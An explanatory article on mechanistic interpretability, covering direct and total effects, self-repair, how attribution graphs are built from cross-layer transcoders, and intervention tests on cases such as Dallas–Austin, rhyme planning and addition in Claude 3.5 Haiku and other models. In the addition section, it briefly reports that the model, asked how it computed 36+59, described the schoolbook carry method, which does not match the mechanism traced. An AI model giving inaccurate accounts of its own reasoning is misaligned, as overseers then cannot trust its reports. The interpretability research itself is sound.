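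Suppose the office feature is inactive, so the colour feature activates the school-bus feature at 5. The school-bus feature raises the logit of "driver" and lowers the logit of "painter" by 0.3 per unit of activation, or 1.5 in all. If a researcher switches the colour feature off, the logit of "painter" falls by the 2 that the colour feature added directly, but rises by 1.5 because the school-bus feature also becomes inactive. The total effect of the colour feature is therefore 0.5. If the office feature were active, the school-bus feature would be inactive either way, and the total effect would be 2.

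Multiplying along the chain gives a slightly different answer. The colour feature contributes 4 to the school-bus feature's sum, and 4 × −0.3 is −1.2 rather than −1.5. The answers differ because removing the colour feature puts the sum below the threshold, so the school-bus feature's activation drops from 5 to 0 instead of from 5 to 1. Even when every weight is known exactly, a feature's calculated contribution can differ from the effect of removing it.

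This may also explain why Hoang and Chatterjee found that removing the same feature changed the logits in different directions depending on the context. A feature's direct effect varies in size but always favours the same words, so the variation in direction must come largely from the parts of the model that respond to the feature.

In experiments on real models, direct and total effects often differ. McGrath and colleagues measured both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model, using prompts about facts. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect on the top answer was larger than the total effect, which they measured by replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt. When they replaced one attention layer's output this way, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before.

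Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern for single attention heads in several families of models. In their illustration, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct word's score, but disabling it lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the model makes up the other 0.3, which they called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to normalisation. Without the head's output, the final vector is usually smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have a larger effect.

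In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair comes from opposing units that were active all along, like the school-bus feature in the example, rather than from backup units that switch on when something is missing. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activity in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite statement, rather than simply switching the neurons off.

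Ahmad and colleagues then measured the responses of 81 later units, chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed reliably as the signal changed. A straight line fitted to three steps predicted two further steps with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. Of these 68 units, 52 counteracted the neurons that carried the answer and 16 passed their signal on. The straight line is evidence against backup units that stay idle until the signal disappears, but it holds only within the normal range of activity. The method of choosing units may also have affected how many of them opposed the signal. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for a different kind of test.

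Their results also support the formula for the link between two features, although they come from neurons and similar units rather than transcoder features. A later unit responded more strongly when its read direction better matched the write direction of the main neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The match predicted how strongly the unit responded, but not whether it would help or oppose the main neurons.

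### From the next token to the rest of the text

Every effect described so far has been on a single next token. Once chosen, that token becomes part of the input and can activate features too, so a small initial effect can grow.

Suppose the colour feature raises the logits of the ten painting words by 1 at every step, and that writing one of them raises all ten by 1 more, so that the text itself helps to maintain the subject. The chance that the first token is a painting word is 23% with the feature and 10% without it. If the model writes one, the chance that the second token is also a painting word is 45% with the feature and 23% without it. Averaged over both possibilities for the first token, the chance for the second is 28% with the feature and 11% without it, so the gap grows from 13 to 17 percentage points in one step. Over ten tokens, the chance of at least one painting word is 93%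 with the feature and 65% without it.

The best-documented form of this reinforcement is repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured the probability of a sentence after up to ten copies of it in the context. The probability rose substantially in every model tested, and a single repeated token was enough to start the process. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect is stronger for sentences that were already more probable. A model that always picks its most probable token is therefore especially likely to get stuck in a loop. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that random sampling weakens the effect. All three studies are about repeated wording, so they support reinforcement of a topic only indirectly.

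A model's own output can also affect its later text even when the model doesn't repeat it exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the models made later. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Reasoning might also weaken the reinforcement of topics, but the study tested only errors.

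A feature's effect at one position can reach later tokens even if the next word stays the same. At each position, the model stores the keys and values that its attention heads computed, and later positions can use them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes these stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and the change influences the text that follows.

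Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, changed the internal activity of four models over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, then made no further changes. Across five tasks, changing a single token often had much of the effect of changing every token. The effect could have persisted through the stored activity, the newly written words or both, and their experiments don't separate the two. They could be separated by making the changed and unchanged models continue with the same words and comparing their probabilities at each step. Any remaining difference would have to come from the stored activity.

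## Tracing a chain on a single prompt: how attribution graphs are built

The example with "yellow" and "painter" had only a few invented features, so a reader could follow every contribution by hand. On a real prompt, a hundred or more features may be active at each token, with millions of connections between them. An attribution graph maps these connections for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues explain how to build one, using the example prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

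Earlier researchers had linked learned features into graphs. In 2024, Marks and colleagues connected features from sparse autoencoders to explain tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 of these features accounted for most of a 70-million-parameter model's behaviour on such tasks, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail were smaller and accounted for much less. Their method also needed a set of prompts for each task and only estimated the strength of each link, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*. Dunefsky and colleagues instead used transcoders, which let researchers calculate the direct links on a single prompt exactly. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes and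 a new way to remove unimportant parts of the graph.

### Training a substitute for the MLP layers

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which researchers train once for each model and can then use on any prompt. At each layer, an encoder converts the residual stream into feature activations:

activations at layer L = JumpReLU(encoder matrix at L × residual stream at L)

Each row of the encoder matrix is one feature's read direction. A decoder then predicts the output of each MLP layer from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

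predicted MLP output at layer L = sum over all layers K up to L of (decoder matrix from K to L × activations at K)

In a model with 18 MLP layers, a feature in layer 3 therefore has 16 write directions, one for each layer from 3 to 18. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖predicted MLP output − actual MLP output‖²

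sparsity penalty = λ × sum over features of tanh(c × ‖write vector‖ × activation)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The write vector is all of a feature's write directions joined end to end. Without its length in the formula, training could shrink the penalty by making activations tiny and write directions very long. Tanh rises almost in proportion to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1, so no feature adds more than λ to the penalty, however active it is. The penalty therefore mostly limits the number of active features.

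Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. They estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take more than 3,800 hours.

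### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

Putting the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, and the best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
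2. At every layer and position, they add an error term, which is the actual MLP output minus the predicted one.
3. They fix the attention weights and divisors at the recorded values.

If an MLP layer outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). With all the error terms included, the local replacement model produces exactly the same logits as the original model.

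This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make even a transcoder that always predicted zero match just as well. The two models may also respond differently as soon as something changes, since the error terms and fixed values are specific to this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which becomes less accurate farther from that point. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to changes. Anthropic researchers have built toy examples, published in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread, in which a transcoder uses a different mechanism from the network it imitates.

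### Calculating the edges

An attribution graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes. Each edge from a source s to a target t has a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the target's sum. That amount includes effects through every route in the residual stream and the attention heads, but excludes routes through other features. In the earlier example, the edge from the "yellow" feature to the colour feature has a weight of 2 × 1 = 2. Embeddings and error terms have no separate activation, so the calculation uses their vectors directly.

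Adding up the routes one by one would take too long, because each layer has several heads and so multiplies the number of routes. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes. Software for training neural networks already calculates such changes by working backwards from the output. For an attribution graph, the researchers start this backward pass from the target's read direction. They hold the attention weights, divisors and MLP outputs fixed so that only direct routes count.

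The backward pass produces the direction that the target effectively reads at every earlier layer and position. This is the same backward translation as in the "yellow" example, but for all heads and layers at once. The edge weight is the dot product of this direction and the vector that a source writes at the same layer and position. If the source writes to several layers before the target, the researchers add up the dot products.

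One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so a full graph takes one pass per target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features. Each graph then took a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

The edges fully account for each feature's sum before the threshold:

sum for t = total of A(s→t) over all sources s

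This is because everything in the residual stream comes from an embedding, a feature or an error term. With attention and normalisation fixed, each contribution reaches the target without affecting the others, as in the school-bus example. Transcoders that have learned constants add them to the total. The edges show what attention carried from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the source position.

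### Finding the nodes that matter most

A node can affect the output through other nodes, so its importance can't be judged only by the size of its direct edge to the output. An example graph with invented weights shows another way to judge importance. Its four nodes are the token "Digital", a feature for that word, a "say D_" feature that promotes acronyms starting with D, and the "DAG" logit.

The token is the only source of the "Digital" feature. The "say D_" feature receives 1 from the token and 3 from the "Digital" feature. The logit receives −1 from the token, 1 from the "Digital" feature and 3 from "say D_". Ameisen and colleagues first remove the minus signs, then divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same target:

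| Target | From the token | From "Digital" | From "say D_" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "say D_" feature | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "DAG" logit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These numbers form a matrix, A, whose remaining row and column contain only zeros. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A contains the strengths of all paths with one edge, A² those with two edges, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

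B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and the inverse gives the whole sum in one calculation. The last row of B contains each node's influence on the logit. The next table breaks this influence down by path length.

| Source | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence on "DAG" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| "Digital" feature | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.65 |
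| "say D_" feature | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The "Digital" feature's direct edge is a third as strong as that of "say D_", but its total influence is slightly larger because it also works through "say D_". The token has an influence of 1 because everything in this small graph starts there. In a real graph, tokens and error nodes share that total, and if the error nodes have a large share, much of the output remains unexplained.

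Influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a node supports or opposes the output. The token's direct edge lowers the "DAG" logit but still adds 0.20 to the token's influence. If a graph includes several possible output tokens, the method averages their rows of B, giving more weight to more probable tokens.

Pruning then removes the less important parts of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for up to about 80% of the total influence. They recalculate the influence of the remaining nodes and score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. The edge from "Digital" to "say D_" would score 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. They keep the highest-scoring edges, which together account for up to 98% of the total score.

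Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The researchers chose both percentage thresholds by hand, and the graph's size depends on them. For another acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. So a feature missing from a pruned graph may still have been active and had some effect.

### Labelling and grouping features

The researchers then label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly and the tokens it promotes. For more abstract features, they also look at the neighbouring nodes. They found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, but people also make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, at first labelled the lookup table feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as "sum ends in 5", because such sums often came next in the texts.

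Several features often play the same role on a prompt. In the acronym graph, for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers combine them into a group called a supernode. They can group features that respond to similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to test. They included one feature in a "Michael Jordan" group because it was active on his name, even though it responds more strongly to "synergy".

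Without grouping features, many chains would be hard to recognise from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The apparently single "say during" step is a set of narrower features that varies from prompt to prompt.

After grouping, the acronym graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. The "Digital" features activate "say D_" features, and the "Analytics" features activate a "say _A" feature, where the underscore stands for any letter. Both paths lead to "say DA_". The "Group" features promote G as the third letter, and all three paths contribute to "say DAG" and the final logit. Other features activate when the text is in the middle of an acronym. "National" has little influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where the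 model attends.

Grouping features by hand can take one to two hours per graph, so several teams have tried to automate it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups, for between 5 and 60 cents per graph. To test the groups, they gave a language model a description of each one and ten text samples, and asked it to pick the five that activate the group's features. It was right 82% to 84% of the time for the automatic groups and 82% for groups made by people. On 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the unstated state or country.

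This test checks only whether a group is easy to describe, so a group can pass even if its features don't work together in the model. The method also ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, and its labels were too coarse to explain arithmetic. Two other methods use more information about what the features do. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features that have similar inputs and similar effects on the output, and separates features with opposite effects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by their activity on additional prompts.

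### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so each chain in it is a hypothesis about the original model. According to the acronym graph, suppressing the "Analytics" features should weaken "say _A", then "say DA_" and "say DAG", and lower the probability of "DAG". To test predictions like this, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a group to the negative of its normal activation and ran the original model. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as predicted.

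Suppressing "say _A" in this way barely changed the output. The effect appeared only when the researchers used −5 times the normal activation. They explain this partly by the group having only one feature, while "say D_" has six. A weak result can therefore mean that a group is incomplete rather than that the graph is wrong, so a graph is hard to refute with a single test.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, which complicates these experiments. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model, the activity in layer 2 causes part of the activity in layer 3. Changing what the feature writes to both layers would then count part of its effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this problem:

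1. The researchers choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5.
2. They calculate what the MLP outputs in this range would be if only the chosen features changed.
3. They fix the MLP outputs at these values and let the later layers of the original model respond normally, except that the attention weights stay fixed.

Some agreement with the graph is then guaranteed. Suppose the graph has an edge of 4 from feature X to feature Y, and the range ends where Y reads the residual stream. If the researchers reverse X's activation, its contribution changes from 4 to −4. With attention and normalisation fixed, Y's sum must fall by 8, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. A drop in Y therefore can't show whether the graph is right. The test becomes informative when Y's change has to pass through later MLP layers of the original model to reach another feature or the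 output.

The end of the range also affects the result. The "Analytics" features act mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. If the range includes these layers, their MLP outputs are fixed, so the effect on "DAG" should shrink. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, but it makes the effect look larger than choosing a layer in advance would.

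An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range after each change. It includes effects that constrained patching blocks, but it relies on the transcoder at every step, so errors can accumulate.

Another check is whether changing other features would have had the same effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* compared the identified features with the same number of randomly chosen active features, and changing the random ones had little effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a stricter comparison, with features that have as much influence in the graph as the labelled group but were not chosen for their meaning.

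### What cross-layer features can hide

The same method works with per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to its own layer, but the chains become longer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. One per-layer path had seven edges and consisted entirely of features for Copenhagen. This repetition may offset the growth of the residual stream from layer to layer, which in many models makes older information relatively weaker unless later layers strengthen it. A cross-layer feature can represent all of this strengthening with one node.

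The shorter, cross-layer graph may also leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then strengthen each other over several layers. None of this appears in the cross-layer graph. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph shows the wrong mechanism even though it reaches the right answer.

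*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this problem in a small network whose mechanism is known. The network takes four inputs. Its first layer checks whether the first two differ and whether the last two differ, and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the answer. The per-layer transcoders found both steps.

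The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it is smaller for one feature that writes to several layers than for separate features in each of those layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined write vector of length 2, the square root of 1² + 1² + 1² + 1². Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have write vectors whose lengths add up to 4.

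Evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all direct contributions to the output in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Some shift toward early layers is expected even without skipped steps, because everything an early feature writes to later layers counts as its contribution.

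Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and correctly continues one of its lists of verbs with "sell". Per-layer graphs contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the true mechanism is unknown and that the per-layer transcoders may have added steps the model doesn't take. But because the verb features affect both texts, memorisation is probably only part of the explanation.

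The researchers propose penalising each write direction separately or limiting how many layers a feature can write to, but they had not tested either change. A reader who tried a version of the first on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Until a solution has been tested, building both kinds of graph for the same prompt is a practical way to look for missing steps.

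According to *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by five organisations, cross-layer transcoders still usually explain more of the output than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though the gap isn't dramatic. The review also reports that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from a layer's input to its output, imitated the MLP layers more accurately, but in GPT-2 the resulting graphs were no more complete.

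### Open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free version of the method that participants in the company's fellowship programme had developed. The software, circuit-tracer, builds and prunes graphs and changes features in the original model. Hanna and colleagues report that it works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions without requiring users to program, and its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint review. The research group EleutherAI has released a separate library, Attribute.

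These tools need a transcoder for the model under study, and training one still takes a lot of computing power and storage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Even for this small model, the recorded activity needed for training would have taken up about 20 terabytes, so they compressed it to about 4. Researchers can avoid this work by using ready-made transcoders. In *Believe it or Not*, for example, Singhal and Kumar used a published set called Gemma Scope 2 to study a 1-billion-parameter model.

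Each graph still covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. But automatic labelling lets researchers search many graphs for interesting cases. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 1,000 excerpts from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and considered two of those interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the model continued writing, it named the North Fork of the Flathead River.

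## Case studies: chains that were traced and then tested by intervention

In March 2025, Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. traced chains on a series of prompts and tested them by changing features in the original model, usually Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey et al. labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not redraw the groups to fit the results. Other groups have since repeated some of the tests on smaller models.

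### Dallas, Texas and Austin

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route through "Texas" and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the two-step route, "capital" features also activate a group of "say a capital" features. This group and the "Texas" features both promote "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features.

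The researchers tested the two-step route by suppressing one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. The groups that barely changed are important evidence, because an intervention that merely disrupted the model would have weakened them too.

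Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the middle step. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", which gave them a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but places that aren't US states needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

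These tests show that the model used the state to choose a capital, but not how much of the answer "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Setting features to negative values removes more than they originally contributed, and a strong enough California signal could outweigh the shortcut as well.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2 2B. Before the change, "Austin" was the most likely next token, at 44%. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, in layers 16 to 21 only. "Sacramento" then became the most likely token at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. The two-step route therefore also exists in a small model from another company. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have traced the same kind of task through neurons instead of learned features.

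### Michael Jordan and basketball

The steps in the Dallas chain follow one another, but in other cases the main paths run in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and activates "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at Jordan's name and activates features for discussions of basketball, which promote "basketball" and lower the score of "football".

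If the paths are separate, suppressing one should leave the other mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" features and the "Michael Jordan" features in separate runs. Each change had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a much smaller effect on the other group of features. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second path also had a large effect on the logit.

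It remains unclear how the model recognises Jordan. The group of features at his name includes some for "Michael", one in the first layer for his full name, some for other celebrities and some with several unrelated meanings. The graph shows that this group matters, but not how its features work together.

Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a Spanish version of the prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", and found separate features for basketball and for Spanish text. The model normally continued in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal value while the model wrote, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the subject was still basketball, which is consistent with separate paths for language and subject. However, the English continuation was factually wrong, since Jordan never played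 for the Celtics, and they report only one continuation for each condition.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never mentions

The middle step of a chain can also be a concept that several clues in the prompt point to. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

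The word "preeclampsia" isn't in the prompt, but features that normally respond to it were active. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure features and then the features for the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing explanation of the symptoms, were also active.

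When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders, which were the other diagnosis in the graph. Damage to the model's medical knowledge alone would give no reason to expect that particular answer.

That case had one obvious diagnosis, and the results were less clear in a harder one. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness. But features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) also promoted "chest", and they received only weak input from the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was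 comparing the two diagnoses.

### A preschool student and the square root of 27

Isaac Kauvar describes a similar inference in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary notes. He told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model answered that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks or colouring. When he told it to act as a graduate student, or gave it no role, it correctly answered 3√3.

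In the graph, "preschool student" activates features for preschool-age children, although the prompt contains neither an age nor the word "child". These activate features for role-playing as a child, which strengthen the "I don't know" response. A feature for problems that can't easily be solved also strengthens this response. That feature is active even when the model plays a graduate student, so it isn't enough on its own to prevent an answer. It is inactive when the question is about the square root of 25, which the model answers even as a preschool student. Turning the feature up on this easier question made a refusal more likely.

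Kauvar also tested a feature for children speaking. With the feature turned up threefold at every position, the model answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 5 years old!" instead of explaining that it is an AI. This shows the feature can make the model play a child. The experiment doesn't test the earlier link from "preschool student" to the feature, and it uses a different question from the one he traced.

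### A rhyme planned at the line break

The chains so far end with the next word, but Lindsey and colleagues also found one that reached several words ahead. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to write this line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

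The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate "say rabbit" features. The "rabbit" features also affect the words in between. In the graph for "like", they promote features for comparisons, which help the line end in "rabbit".

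When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". To check whether the position mattered, they suppressed the features for both rhymes and strengthened a feature for "green" at one token position after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

Researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its next line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

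"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the planned word overrode the rhyme. The test shows that such a feature can control a line, but not how often the model plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

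*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests for the same behaviour in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In this study, a model counts as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). The second condition excludes cases in which a later word is merely predictable. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need "Austin" to write "is".

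The simplest task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. All five models predicted "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80% for "an", and the two smallest models always predicted "a". A model can find the later word and still get the word before it wrong. In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models worked out how many dogs were left but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

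In a typical graph, "accountant" features are active at the word "is" and activate features that promote "an". The researchers tested this chain in three ways:

- **Switching the planning features off.** On prompts that a model had answered correctly, "an" became less likely.
- **Multiplying them by five.** On prompts that a model had answered wrongly, "an" became much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these have at least part of the mechanism.
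- **Holding all other features fixed.** The planning features could now affect the output only directly, and both effects became much weaker.

The third test is especially useful because it checks a link in the middle of the chain. If the "accountant" features favoured "an" directly, rather than through the other features, holding those other features fixed would have made little difference. None of the changes had much effect on prompts that called for "a", probably because the models tend to write "a" without planning.

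The results for couplets were quite different from those for Claude. The researchers had the models complete 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then reversed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and turned up the features for a rhyme from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. This is forward planning, because a change at the end of the first line affects the last word of the second.

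To test for backward planning, researchers compared two versions of a poem's second line. The model had written one normally and the other while they promoted a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each version and asked the model to finish it, promoting the new rhyme in both cases. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from both, so the earlier words of the changed line had done little to prepare for its ending.

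The graphs suggest that this is because a Qwen-3 model retrieves the rhyme only near the end of the second line, when "near end of line" features make it attend to the end of the first. However, a few of the largest model's graphs contained features for a specific coming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers turned such features up in short stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, but only in a small share of the outputs.

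Size or training may explain why Claude planned whole lines and the Qwen-3 models didn't, but the two studies also used different transcoders and tests. Planning also depended on the task within the Qwen-3 family, where a model could plan for "an accountant" but fail to plan a line of verse.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is the case where researchers know most precisely what each feature does. Ameisen and colleagues recorded feature activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so for these sums they didn't have to guess a feature's role from a sample of texts. They then traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

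The model handles the size of the answer and its last digit separately:

1. **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates "sum is near 92".
2. **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate the lookup table feature for that pair, which activates "sum ends in 5".
3. **Combination.** Both paths, together with a third of intermediate precision, activate "sum ends in 95" features and promote the answer 95.

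The estimate of the sum's size can be quite rough because the last digit identifies the exact answer within that range. Among the numbers from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number did the reverse. When they suppressed the lookup table feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still computed the approximate size but not the last digit.

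The individual answers are harder to explain. With the "6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. Without the 6, it might have added 9 to itself, and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "9" features should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the 98.

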